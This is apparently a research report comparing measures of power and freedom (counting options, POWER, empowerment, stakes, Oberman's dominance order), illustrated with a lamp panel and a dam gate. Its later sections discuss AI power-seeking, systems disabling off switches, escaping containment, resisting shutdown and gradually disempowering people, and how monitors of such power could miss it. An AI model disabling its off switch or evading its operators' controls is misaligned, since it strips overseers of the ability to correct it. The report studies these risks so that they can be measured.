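A ranking can also combine the number of options with the quality of the best one, and Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1993) studied several ways to do this. Foster measures quality by the number of alternatives that the best option beats or ties. In the table below, the people affected rank all 1,026 outcomes in the two rooms, with the shut gate at the top.

| Rule | Lamp panel | Dam gate | More freedom |
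|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1,024 | 2 | Panel |
| Alternatives the best option beats or ties | 1,025 | 1,026 | Gate |
| Average of the two figures | 1,024.5 | 514 | Panel |
| Quality first, number breaks ties | | | Gate |
| Number first, quality breaks ties | | | Panel |
| Both must agree | | | No ranking |

The panel has the higher average because this measure of quality uses only ranks. Saving a town ranks one place above the best lamp colour, and saving a city instead would also rank one place above it.

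Replacing ranks with values does not necessarily help. Foster suggests giving each option a weight and adding up the weights. If the weights are the values of the outcomes, and the colours are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the panel scores 512 and the gate 100, because enough trivial options can outweigh a disaster when their values are added.

Averaging the number of options in a set with the number of alternatives its best option beats or ties also means that adding the same option to two sets can reverse their ranking. Suppose one set has three options and its best beats or ties seven alternatives, while another has four options and its best beats or ties five. The averages are 5 and 4.5. If both sets gain an option that beats or ties eight alternatives, the averages become 6 and 6.5, so the second set now ranks higher. Foster's larger worry is that such formulas look ad hoc without an explanation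 of why options that a person will never choose should be valuable.

His own explanation is that people may not yet know what they will want. He ranks A at least as high as B if, for every preference the person might turn out to have, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. In one of his examples, a film fan wants dancing on some nights and fighting on others. The best dance film and the best fight film together offer her more freedom than two films that compromise between dancing and fighting. This ranking is close to Oberman's dominance order, and neither can rank the two rooms if the person might care about either one alone.

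The economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) removed such gaps by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option. POWER has the same structure. Foster notes that if all preference orderings are possible and equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to the cardinality rule. In that case the panel again ranks higher, for the same reason it does under POWER when every outcome is equally likely to matter.

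### Plausible principles that conflict

Gustafsson thinks that no further adjustment will produce a satisfactory ranking, at least if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. He defends five conditions that its value should then meet and shows, using only three outcomes from the two rooms, that they contradict one another.

Because people can reasonably differ over green and blue, {green, blue} offers better freedom of choice than {green}. Adding an option never makes freedom of choice worse, so {green, blue, dry town} is at least as good as {green, blue}. But if every rational person must prefer a dry town to either colour, the colours add nothing to {dry town}, so {green, blue, dry town} is no better than {dry town}. {dry town} is no better than {green}, since neither offers a choice. By transitivity, {green, blue} is no better than {green}, which contradicts the first claim.

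Each of the rules above therefore violates at least one of the conditions. The cardinality rule violates the condition that clearly inferior options add nothing, and the indirect utility rule violates the condition that single options are on a par. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice is not valuable for its own sake, although he accepts that it often helps people get better outcomes.

### The amount of freedom and its value

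The philosopher Ian Carter would leave importance out of the measure of freedom. On his account, the freedom to do something trivial is still a freedom, and an option's importance affects how valuable the freedom is, not how much of it there is. Cote, who disagrees with Carter about how to measure freedom, accepts this distinction.

Carter's main argument, as Cote presents it, is that freedom has value that does not depend on any particular option. Prisoners can rejoice on the day of their release without having anything specific they want to do. Like the defenders of empowerment, Carter also argues that people who are uncertain about their future aims have reason to want freedom, as they want money. He adds that liberals try to stay neutral between ideas of a good life, and that outsiders often cannot tell which options matter to whom. A measure that gave less weight to trivial options would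 require somebody to judge for everyone which options are trivial.

He also argues that weighting options by value makes a measure of overall freedom redundant. If an option increases people's freedom only because it is valuable, we already have a reason to provide it. The same argument applies to power. If a monitor's reading is high because the town matters, the reading adds nothing to the judgement its designers had already made.

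Another problem with weighting options by how much people want them is that a person's freedom can then change when only their desires do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a contented slave. If freedom meant being able to do what one desires, slaves could become free by learning to desire less. A person at the dam who stopped caring about the town would lose freedom, even though the switch worked as well as before.

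Some philosophers, such as Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka, accept Carter's conclusion about redundancy and are not troubled by it. They hold that only specific freedoms matter, such as freedom of speech or conscience, so they see no need for a total. The disagreement is about whether freedom is valuable apart from the particular options it contains. Gustafsson's paradox does not settle this, because Carter's comparison with money requires only that freedom be useful.

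Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that the trouble with Pattanaik and Xu's axioms comes from confusing freedom with freedom of choice, and that a person can have freedom without having freedom of choice. On this view, the no-choice axiom could be true of choice but not of freedom. Cote, by contrast, considers it beyond doubt that people who can do only one thing are equally unfree.

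Carter measures freedom as the share of possible actions that nobody prevents a person from taking, and he weights each action by how much space and time its foreseeable effects occupy. His measure therefore need not favour the lamp panel, as a simple count of options would. If one person's clap can start an avalanche and another's cannot, the first person's freedom to clap counts for more. Where the effects of different actions overlap, he counts the overlap once.

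His measure would therefore probably rank the dam gate higher without taking anyone's values into account, because a flood covers a whole town, while all 1,024 colours light the same room. But the gate would score the same if it stood above an empty plain the size of the town, and a keystroke that erased every medical record in the town would score close to zero.

Cote doubts that overlap captures how varied a person's options are. Two distant pizzerias are different places to eat, although the meals are alike, while someone at a laptop can watch a film, mark essays or play chess without leaving the chair. Carter also has to choose a smallest unit of space and time to keep the number of possible actions finite, so his measure, like empowerment, depends on how finely somebody describes the world.

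## Who decides what is at stake, and can stakes be combined with bits?

A measure needs a utility to rank the dam gate above the lamp panel because a town matters more than a colour, and somebody has to supply that utility. It could come from the agent whose power is being measured, from the people the outcomes affect, or from an average over goals that nobody in particular holds. The scores of the two rooms depend on which source is used.

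### The agent's own utility

If the agent's own utility sets the stakes, a keeper who doesn't care about the town has no stakes at the dam, even though the switch works.

The utility a person started with is still a natural choice for measuring what they have lost. Oberman compares the value someone could have secured before they began relying on an AI adviser with the value they can expect now, using their starting utility for both. An assistant therefore can't hide a loss by changing what the person wants, although Oberman leaves the study of such changes to later work.

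The same choice works badly as a warning about an AI system. A system that is indifferent to the town could flood it as a side effect of some other plan, yet the stakes at the dam are zero when measured by the system's own utility. Gallow also points out, in *Instrumental Divergence*, that if power means the ability to pursue your own ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. In that case, we learn nothing about the world from the claim that agents with many different goals would want power.

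### The utilities of the people affected

The figure of 100 for the dam came from the people affected by the outcomes. Such figures are hard to obtain because choices don't reveal the size of a person's utility.

One common answer is to rate outcomes for each person from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best. Suppose the town has 1,000 residents, and each rates a flood 0, a dry town 1, and the lamp's colours within 0.01 of each other. Adding up their utilities gives stakes of 1,000 at the gate and at most 10 at the panel. But suppose people in another city can see the lamp and have preferences only about its colour, so their worst colour gets 0 and their best gets 1. If 1,001 of them agree about colours, the panel has higher stakes than the gate, because the scale gives their mild preferences the same weight as the residents' preference for not being flooded.

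People may also disagree about which outcome is worse. Suppose opening the gate ruins 500 households and irrigates 500 farms, and each household loses as much as each farm gains. The total is the same whether the gate is open or shut, so stakes calculated from the total are zero. If each loss or gain counts as 1, stakes calculated for each person and then added come to 1,000. The total is the right figure for judging which position of the gate is better overall, but the person-by-person figure is a better measure of the keeper's power, because the keeper decides which half of the district suffers.

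The numbers are still not arbitrary. To rank the two rooms by their stakes, people need to agree only that the difference between a flooded town and a dry one is larger than the difference between the best and worst colours, not on the exact figure of 100. Almost everybody would agree to that. The exact figure matters when the comparison is close, or when a designer has to trade stakes against something else.

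### A prior over rewards

When an agent's goals are unknown, a researcher can average over possible goals, as Turner and colleagues do in POWER. The average requires a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions, and changing the prior reversed the ranking of the two rooms. Some critics have asked whether any prior can express ignorance of an agent's goals and still support conclusions about power.

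In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney assumes that relabelling the outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, that the prior excludes no range of utilities, and that the agent has some preference among outcomes. He proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict which one the agent is more likely to choose under every prior that meets these conditions.

The proof compares two positions. In one, the agent removes one outcome, and chance picks among the rest with equal probability. In the other, the agent makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, an agent that is easy to please, valuing nine outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, expects 1 from removing the bad outcome and 0.92 from boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, expects 0.11 from removing a worthless outcome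 and 0.25 from boosting its favourite. Both kinds of agent are compatible with total ignorance about which outcome is which, so that ignorance doesn't determine which position gives more power. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived purely from first principles will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents do.

For the lamp and the dam, his assumptions give an answer that is wrong for anyone worried about the town. As in the vote over relabelled goals, they imply that an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the panel as the gate.

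Thorstad objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that we learn little about an actual agent by relabelling its goals. He imagines meeting an old lady at a crossing and valuing helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we shuffle these values between the outcomes, half of the arrangements rank robbery highest. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters rank some crime highest. But he is no more likely to commit a crime, because his values came from his upbringing and character. Similarly, how much a flood matters does not depend on the number of lamp colours.

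Turner and colleagues usually represent an agent that has been switched off by a single state, which it can never leave. Thorstad also considers replacing that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as ones in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can't leave it. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. If we accept this, the danger has an easy remedy, which is to tell AI systems about Dreamland. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it abandons the assumption that having more states makes a position more attractive.

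The lamp panel resembles Dreamland in that many of its colours are nearly the same. Suppose every goal in the prior sorts the 1,024 colours into eight groups and values all the colours in a group equally. With rewards between 0 and 1, the panel's POWER falls from 0.999 to 0.889, still above the gate's 0.667. The panel would drop below the gate only if every goal valued all the colours equally. Valuing similar outcomes alike therefore narrows the gap but does not account for the stakes.

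Defenders of priors can answer that random goals have consequences. Gallow finds that even with randomly selected desires, rational agents favour options that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. Thorstad accepts this result about options but thinks it does not show that agents would disempower people. He thinks that conclusion needs substantive assumptions about what the agents want and how developers train them.

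A prior could include such assumptions. The formula for POWER accepts any distribution, so a researcher could estimate one from the goals that trained systems pursue in tests. The disagreement would then be about the quality of the estimate, which evidence can improve. The score would still depend partly on who made the estimate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that the prior in their measure of goal revelation belongs to the observer trying to infer the goal. With POWER, too, two monitors with different priors would report different amounts of power for the same agent in the same position.

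### An order that needs no weights

Oberman postpones the choice of weights. He first ranks positions only where every possible utility gives the same ranking, then adds weights if someone needs a number.

The ranking starts from the futures an agent can bring about. Each future is a table of the share of the agent's discounted time that goes to each state and action. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, if the gate is shut now and the keeper holds it open from the next step onwards, the table has a tenth of the time with the gate shut and nine tenths with it open. The set of all such tables describes everything the agent could do from its present state. One state ranks at least as high as another if its set contains the other's.

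One state ranks at least as high as another if it offers every future the other offers. This is equivalent to having at least as much attainable utility for every utility function. A larger set of futures can't have a lower maximum, and if the other state offers a future that this one lacks, some utility function values that future above everything available here. The order therefore doesn't depend on a prior or on anyone's judgement of what matters.

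Strictly applied, the order never ranks two different states, because its tables include the present moment. The goal of being at the dam, for example, always favours someone who is already there, since anyone else needs at least one step to arrive. This does not affect Oberman's paper, which compares a person in a single state at different levels of reliance on advice. Comparing rooms requires leaving out the present moment, as POWER does, or using Tarsney's closely related order, which depends only on the probabilities of final outcomes.

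That version ranks several of the dam gates. A working switch lets the keeper set the probability that the gate opens anywhere from 0 to 1. If "open" works only half the time, the range is 0 to 0.5, which lies inside the first range, so the working switch ranks higher. Both switches rank above a gate that is locked shut, where the probability is always 0, and a gate set by a coin toss, where it is always 0.5. The locked gate and the coin toss are not ranked against each other, because someone who wants a flood prefers the coin toss and someone who wants a dry town prefers the lock.

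Tarsney shows that, if we idealise a little, the order covers some important general cases without anyone having to say what is at stake. An agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, so survival ranks at least as high as destruction. Free information never lowers an agent's position, because the agent can ignore it. And an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would rank above everyone who couldn't.

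The panel and the gate remain unranked. Comparing them requires what Oberman calls a scalarization, a rule that assigns a number to each set of futures and never gives a larger set a lower number. Several such rules exist, and each needs further input.

| Measure | Further input | Lamp panel | Dam gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, in bits | Which outcomes count as different | 10 | 1 |
| POWER | A prior, here all rewards between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.667 |
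| Stakes | The utility of the people affected | 1 | 100 |
| Largest shift from the default | What would happen without the agent | 1 | 1 |

The last row uses the measure Oberman applies to an AI adviser's power, which is the most probability the adviser can move away from the course events would otherwise take. If the lamp would have stayed red and the gate shut, turning the lamp green and flooding the town each move all of the probability, so the two rooms get the same score. Oberman concedes that this measure can't distinguish a small change from a catastrophic one. He notes that a finer version would need a measure of distance between states, which his setting doesn't provide. For the dam and the lamp, that distance would have to come from a judgement of stakes.

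When the order ranks one position above another, all four measures score it at least as high. Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, does not always do so, because it allows for people making mistakes and can therefore give a longer menu a lower score. The order assumes that an agent can use every option it has, which is a serious idealisation for people facing thousands of options.

### Four requirements that pull against each other

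Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of power in his setting, where a person takes advice from an AI system:

- It must not depend on a prior over reward functions, since the person has one utility.
- It must track the ability to make outcomes different, and not how valuable the available outcomes happen to be.
- It must be exactly zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and must equal the power of an agent acting directly when the person follows all the advice.
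- It must allow a subtraction that gives the person's loss, the gap between what they could have attained at the start and what they attain now.

He concludes that POWER fails the first two requirements, because it relies on a prior and mixes control with luck. Empowerment meets both but fails the last one. A fall of three bits doesn't show how much less the person can attain by their own standards, so he uses empowerment only as a check. The dominance order meets every requirement that applies to it, but it leaves too many pairs unranked to give a figure for the loss. He proposes separate measures for the person and the AI system.

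The room with the locked gate suggests that no single number could meet both the requirement about loss and the requirement about steering. Suppose the keeper wants a dry town, and an assistant removes the switch and locks the gate shut. The keeper still gets 100, so by the requirement about loss, the measure should not change. But the keeper can no longer affect the gate, so by the requirement about steering, the measure should fall. Oberman's index of loss stays at zero. His fuller definition of a person's power, which lists the value they can guarantee under every possible utility, does change, because someone who wanted the gate open could no longer get it.

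The stakes fall from 100 to 0 when the switch disappears, which satisfies the requirement about steering, but that figure doesn't measure a loss to this keeper either. None of the four requirements concerns whether what the agent can change matters. Importance enters only through the utility used to calculate loss.

### Why probabilities alone are not enough

Decision theorists met the same problem when they tried to put a value on information. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that no theory based only on the probabilities of outcomes could describe how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so Howard thought the consequences of the outcomes had to be considered too.

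Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The cost of the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the company bids below its rivals, it earns its bid minus the cost. With no further information, its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Knowing the cost would add 1/96 to the expected profit, while knowing the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it.

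The difference remains even when the amount of information is the same. Suppose a consultant can reveal only whether one of the two quantities lies in the upper or lower half of its range. This gives one bit about either quantity, but the bit about the cost is worth 1/128 and the bit about the rival bid is worth 1/32, four times as much. The company would make nearly the same bid whatever the cost, but it would bid very differently if it knew the rival bid.

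Howard's argument also applies to empowerment, which describes a channel from the agent to the world rather than from the world to the agent. A bit of control is worth the difference in value between the two outcomes it lets the agent choose between.

### A case where bits do measure value

Stakes and bits coincide in one famous case, which John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, described in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). A gambler receives a tip over a noisy line before each bet. The odds are fair, so an outcome with a probability of one in k pays k times the money bet on it. The gambler can reinvest all winnings and wants wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Kelly proved that the highest possible growth rate, in doublings per bet, equals the information in the tip, in bits.

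Suppose a gambler bets on coin tosses using tips that are right 90% of the time. Each tip carries 0.53 bits. The gambler's best plan is to bet 80% of their money on each tip. A win then multiplies their money by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2, which averages out to 0.53 doublings per bet, or growth of about 44%.

Fair odds are one reason the two figures match. A perfect tip on a race between 1,024 equally matched horses multiplies the gambler's money by 1,024, or ten doublings, while a perfect tip on a race between two doubles it. Under these rules, control is worth more when there are more possible outcomes, so a gambler should prefer the equivalent of the lamp panel. But the damage from a flood doesn't depend on how many other settings the dam's control has.

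Reinvestment is another reason. Kelly considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, and concluded that he should maximise his expected winnings on each bet. A perfect tip on a coin toss, which carries one bit, then gains him a dollar, but it would gain him a hundred if the limit were a hundred dollars. Once the size of the bet is fixed from outside, as the value of the town is, the number of bits no longer determines what the information is worth.

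### A bound that joins bits and stakes

Bits can still limit how much an agent gains from a given set of stakes. The bound below is an original calculation from two standard results, the data-processing inequality and Pinsker's inequality.

Let G be the agent's goal, which may vary from one occasion to the next, and let S be the outcome. The steering gain is the value the agent gets by matching outcomes to its goal. It equals the average value of the outcomes that follow from each goal, minus the average value if we paired the same goals and outcomes at random. The stakes are the largest difference in value, under any one goal, between the best and worst outcomes.

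The argument takes three steps.

1. If we change the probabilities of the outcomes, the average value can change by at most the stakes times the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move. Oberman uses the same inequality to turn influence into loss of value. Here it means that the gain is at most the stakes times the distance between the actual pairing of goals with outcomes and the random one. The distance is never more than 1.

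2. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(I × ln 2 / 2), where I is the mutual information between goal and outcome in bits.

3. The goal can affect the outcome only through the agent's actions. By the data-processing inequality, I is therefore no larger than the information that the actions transmit, which is no larger than empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same reasoning in their chain of bounds.

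Together these give

steering gain ≤ stakes × the smaller of 1 and √(bits × ln 2 / 2)

To check the bound, suppose the person at the dam is equally likely to want the gate open or shut, and the position they want is worth 100 to them and the other 0. With a working switch they always get 100, and by chance they would average 50, so the gain is 50. At the panel, each colour is equally likely to be the one wanted, and that colour is worth 1 and the others 0. Chance would average 1/1,024, so the gain is 1 − 1/1,024.

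| Control | Bits | Stakes | Steering gain | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp panel | 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Dam gate | 1 | 100 | 50 | 58.9 |
| Dam gate whose switch does the opposite 40% of the time | 0.029 | 100 | 10 | 10.03 |

The faulty switch provides less than 0.03 bits, yet its user gains ten times as much as the panel's user does with 10 bits. A monitor that ignored anything below 0.1 bits would miss the switch. The bound is almost exact in this case. When influence over two outcomes is weak, the gain grows with the square root of the bits, so a small fraction of a bit can matter a great deal if the stakes are high.

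The square root reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits. Beyond that, the stakes alone set the bound, so the last seven of the panel's ten bits don't change it.

Replacing empowerment with goal revelation tightens the bound, because goal revelation counts only the information that connects outcomes to goals. On the toggle board, a person with eight distinguishable choices at each of three steps has 9 bits of empowerment over the whole history, but goal revelation is zero, so the steering gain must be zero too. The bound also applies to negative gains. If somebody swaps the wires of the dam switch and the keeper doesn't notice, the gain is −50, the same size as before.

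The bound holds for any distribution of goals, so nobody needs a prior to use it. The gain itself depends on how often the agent has each goal. If 98 keepers in 100 want the gate shut, the gain falls to 3.92, and if fewer than about one in 200 want it open, the gain falls below the panel's 0.999. A keeper who always wants a dry town has no steering gain, because the outcome never varies with the goal, but could still flood the town. Steering gain is therefore a better guide to how well a control serves its users than to the damage they could do with it. The stakes are more relevant to that damage.

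### Weighting the goals inside individual power

Another way to combine the two is to put the stakes inside a logarithm. Individual power is the logarithm of a sum over goals, and each goal counts equally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that this amounts to a uniform prior. Apart from a constant that depends on the number of goals, the score is the logarithm of the chance that a person with a randomly chosen goal would succeed, once the exponent has discounted unreliable success. Someone who thinks the goals matter unequally could multiply each term by a weight:

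weighted power = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of w(g) × C(g)^ζ

Here w(g) is the weight of goal g, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. The formula and the figures below are this report's own calculations. Heitzig and Potham did not propose them, and their neutrality axiom rules out such weights.

Suppose each lamp colour is a goal with a weight of 1, and each position of the gate is a goal with a weight of 2,000. The gate then scores higher than the panel, with log₂ 4,000 (11.97 bits) against log₂ 1,024 (10 bits).

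The weight has to be this large because the logarithm is taken after the sum. If each position of the gate had a weight of 100, the gate would score only 7.64 bits. Its score equals the panel's at a weight of 512, and if the panel had twice as many colours, the gate would need twice that weight. Enough trivial goals can outweigh any important one, as also happens when economists rank options by simply adding up values.

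A worse fault appears when the gate is locked. If nobody can open it, the person has one goal, with a weight of 2,000, and it is already achieved. The score is log₂ 2,000, or 10.97 bits, even though the person has no choice. That is almost one bit more than the panel scores and only one bit away from the score of the room with the working switch. In the unweighted formula, a single forced outcome scores zero, because its weight is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. With any larger weight, the formula counts good fortune as power, which is Oberman's objection to POWER.

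If we repair the measure by subtracting the score that the person would have with no choice, the weight cancels and the measure goes back to counting outcomes. The gate then scores 11.97 − 10.97, which is exactly 1 bit, and the panel keeps its 10 bits.

Subtracting before taking the logarithm keeps the stakes in the measure. The working gate's sum is 4,000 and a forced outcome would give 2,000, so the difference is 2,000. The difference is 1,024 − 1 = 1,023 for the panel and 0 for the locked gate. This ranks the working gate first and the locked gate last. But the figures are no longer in bits, and trivial options still add up, so a panel with 2,002 colours would score higher than the working gate.

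## Which measure matches what AI safety researchers mean by power?

There are several ways to repair a formula that mixes bits with stakes, and the right one depends on what the number is for. Some AI safety researchers want to predict what a capable system would pursue if nobody knew its goal. Others want to know how dangerous a particular system has become, or how much control people still have over their own lives. Researchers use the word "power" for all of these, and whether the lamp panel or the dam gate ranks higher depends on which one they mean.

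### What almost any agent would want

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, a definition that comes from the attempt to predict behaviour. They treat power-seeking as relative. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. In this sense, an agent seeks power when it keeps two options open instead of one, and also when it takes over a country.

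Carlsmith (2021) means nearly the same thing in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where power is whatever is useful in a given environment to many kinds of agent with many kinds of objective. He refers readers to Turner and colleagues for a formal version. He adds that one can think of power as the number of options an agent has, since an agent with more options is more likely to find one it prefers, and suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". This is close to the idea behind counting outcomes.

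However, Carlsmith does not think every option counts. He regards it as a fact about the world that money, computing power, energy, skilled labour and social influence help with most objectives. One of his examples is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two AI teams to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out of their room. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away.

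Carlsmith says the blocks and ramps were resources because what the players did with them affected their rewards. If the room had also contained a thousand lamps that changed nobody's view, the rewards would have given the players no reason to control them. The hiders had no direct use for the ramp, but they wanted it because their opponents could use it.

The lamp panel is more useful than the gate to an agent whose goal could be anything, for the same reasons that it scores higher on POWER when all rewards run from 0 to 1. But few actual agents care which shade a lamp has, and few care about a gate's position for its own sake. The gate is useful to many agents because other people care about it.

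Suppose the keeper can threaten to open the gate, and the residents would grant any one of 2,046 demands to prevent it. The keeper can then bring about any of those concessions, an open gate, or a shut gate with no demand. That makes 2,048 outcomes, or 11 bits, which is more than the panel's 10. If the land below the dam were an empty field, nobody would grant anything and the score would return to 1 bit. The count depends on the stakes even though nobody assigned a value to the town, because people give up more when they have more to lose.

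This works only if the model includes the residents and predicts how they would respond. A model that ends with the gate's position still ranks the panel first. To predict what agents will try to get, a bare count is the right measure when we know nothing about their goals and the outcomes don't affect anyone who might react. Otherwise, it is better to use POWER with a realistic distribution of goals, or a count in a model that includes other people.

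### How dangerous a system has become

Carlsmith's examples of dangerous power-seeking include systems that copy themselves, break out of a contained environment, resist being shut off, weaken human institutions or take control of factories. He concedes that not all unintended power-seeking is particularly harmful. For example, a police robot might pin down the wrong person but otherwise do as people tell it.

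He keeps such cases within his definition of power and deals with seriousness in separate steps of his argument. One step is that some systems will seek power in "high-impact" ways, for example by collectively causing more than a trillion dollars of damage, and the next is that this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. He therefore judges seriousness by the size of the damage, the number of people affected and whether they can recover, and a count of options measures none of these.

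The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) also separates power from harm, with one score for power and another for disutility. It evaluates AI systems on the choices they make in text-based games. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that the benchmark defines power as an agent's "ability to influence the state of the world". The power score is the sum of four quantities: physical energy, money, influence on other characters' wellbeing, and effects on social status.

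On a scale like this, opening the dam gate would presumably score far higher than changing the lamp, because of the energy in the water and the effect on the residents. But somebody has to choose an exchange rate to add energy to money. The score also comes from a sample of games the agent has played, so it measures influence the agent has used. A keeper who could open the gate but never does would get no points for that ability.

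People deciding what an untrusted system may access need to know what it could do and how bad that would be. They would rank the dam first, so the stakes are the better measure for them. The number of bits a system controls can barely change even when it disables its off switch. Suppose a system can bring about 2²⁰ harmless outcomes, about a million, and 1,000 harmful ones. Its operators switch it off whenever it starts on a harmful one, so it can reach only the harmless outcomes and the state of being off, which is 20 bits. If it disables the switch, it can also reach all 1,000 harmful outcomes, but its empowerment rises by little more than a thousandth of a bit. If the harmless outcomes are worth between 0 and 10, being off is worth 0 and the worst harmful outcome is worth −1,000, the stakes rise from 10 to 1,010.

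Empowerment better reflects the effect of disabling an off switch if the operators press the switch at random half the time, whatever the system does. The switch then halves the system's empowerment to 10 bits, and disabling it restores the full 20. But operators want a switch that stops only harmful actions, and that kind barely changes empowerment.

How dangerous an AI system is depends on more than the stakes. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns, but in certain storms supplies only one. The stakes are high, but the system isn't trying to get more computing power or to stop its operators from taking it off the grid, so he considers it much less dangerous than one that is. He makes a similar contrast with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup.

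A measure for this purpose therefore has to be taken repeatedly and cover the controls that people would use to correct the system. A single measurement of the stakes at the grid shows how much harm the system could do at that time. Showing whether its operators could still stop it requires a second measurement, taken after the system has had a chance to interfere with them.

### How much power people keep

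Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any single system taking over. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed people's labour and cooperation. If AI replaces that labour and cooperation, these systems may drift away from what people want. People would then be disempowered, meaning "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

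Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may remain wealthy while their share of influence over the economy and government shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

Counting options is a poor way to detect relative disempowerment. A shopper in a booming automated economy might have more products to choose from every year, and so gain bits of control, while a growing share of the economy serves ends that have nothing to do with people. Elections might still have eight candidates, which gives the electorate 3 bits, as before. But if politicians increasingly rely on AI systems to decide which laws to pass, the choice of candidate affects much less.

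Measures based on value would also miss this if they covered only what each person consumes, so the outcomes have to include what the economy builds and what the government does. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of GDP that AI produces, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. Calling a decision "major" means judging its stakes. If all decisions counted equally, a company in which AI systems chose every typeface and people chose every merger would appear to have handed over control. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the critical thresholds lie and how to tell helpful assistance from displacement.

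Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also separate the power people retain from the power an AI system accumulates, and say that safety requires measures of both. Heitzig and Potham summarise their measure of human power as a function of the "effective number of goals humans can attain". Whether this matches what Kulveit and colleagues mean by power depends on which goals it counts, as the example of an off switch shows.

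Suppose people can have one of two controls over an AI system: an off switch, or a menu of 1,000 display settings that change only how the screen looks. The system is worth 10 to them if it behaves well, 0 if it is off, and −1,000 if it turns harmful. The best display setting is worth 1 more than the worst.

| Measure | Off switch | 1,000 display settings |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 9.97 |
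| POWER, all rewards between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.999 |
| Individual power, every outcome a goal, in bits | 1 | 9.97 |
| Individual power, goals "running" and "off" only, in bits | 1 | 0 |
| Largest shift from the default | 1 | 1 |
| Stakes if the system behaves well | 10 | 1 |
| Stakes if the system turns harmful | 1,000 | 1 |
| Value people can guarantee | 0 | −999 |

The last row shows the best outcome people can guarantee whatever the system does. With the switch, they can guarantee 0 by turning the system off at once, but the menu only lets them choose a pleasant screen while the system does as much harm as it can. Calculating this row requires a figure for how bad the worst outcome would be, but not a prediction of whether the system will turn harmful. The stakes of the switch vary a hundredfold with that prediction.

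A defender of counting can again count outcomes further ahead, but the result is as fragile as it was for the dam. If the model predicts that a harmful system will leave people one way to spend the next day, and that switching it off would leave them 4,096, the switch scores 12 bits and the menu 10. If the model predicts that the system will behave well and leave people all 4,096 options, the switch scores 13 bits and the menu 22.

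Effective empowerment and goal revelation measure what people actually do, so both give the off switch zero if nobody ever presses it. Goal revelation correctly excluded the switches on the toggle board, because they served none of the person's goals. But it also excludes the off switch, the control people need most, because they haven't needed it yet.

The comparison in the table supports measuring the power people keep by the value they can guarantee. Individual power agrees with this measure if the goal family includes the choices that matter, but its formula doesn't ensure that the family includes them.

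### Two measures for one conversation

The idea of a guarantee comes from Oberman, who argues that the human side and the AI side of a relationship need different measures of power. He considers a person who takes advice from an AI system that can only talk. He measures the person's power by what they can still secure, and the adviser's by how far it can move the world from the course it would otherwise take. Oberman thinks a single measure for both would either count the person's own resourcefulness as the adviser's power or miss a message that changes nothing now but closes off later options.

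Let ε (epsilon) be the share of decisions in which the person does what the adviser says. In the remaining decisions they follow a plan of their own. Then

the person's power = for each utility, the most value they can secure when the adviser chooses the messages that are worst for them

the adviser's power = the largest shift its messages can cause in the probabilities of what the person does and what happens

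Both full definitions cover a whole discounted future, but they are easy to work out for a single decision. Suppose the keeper at the dam and the person at the panel each follow an adviser one time in ten. Without the adviser, each would choose the outcome they value most.

| | Lamp panel | Dam gate |
|---|---|---|
| Value the person could secure alone | 1 | 100 |
| Value they can guarantee with the adviser | 0.9 | 90 |
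| Adviser's power | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The person's measure reflects the stakes because it uses the person's own utility, so the keeper has lost 10 and the person at the panel has lost 0.1. The adviser's measure is the same in both rooms because, as Oberman concedes, it does not distinguish a small displacement from a catastrophe of equal probability. Measuring how dangerous the adviser is requires multiplying its power by the stakes, which gives 10 at the dam and 0.1 at the panel.

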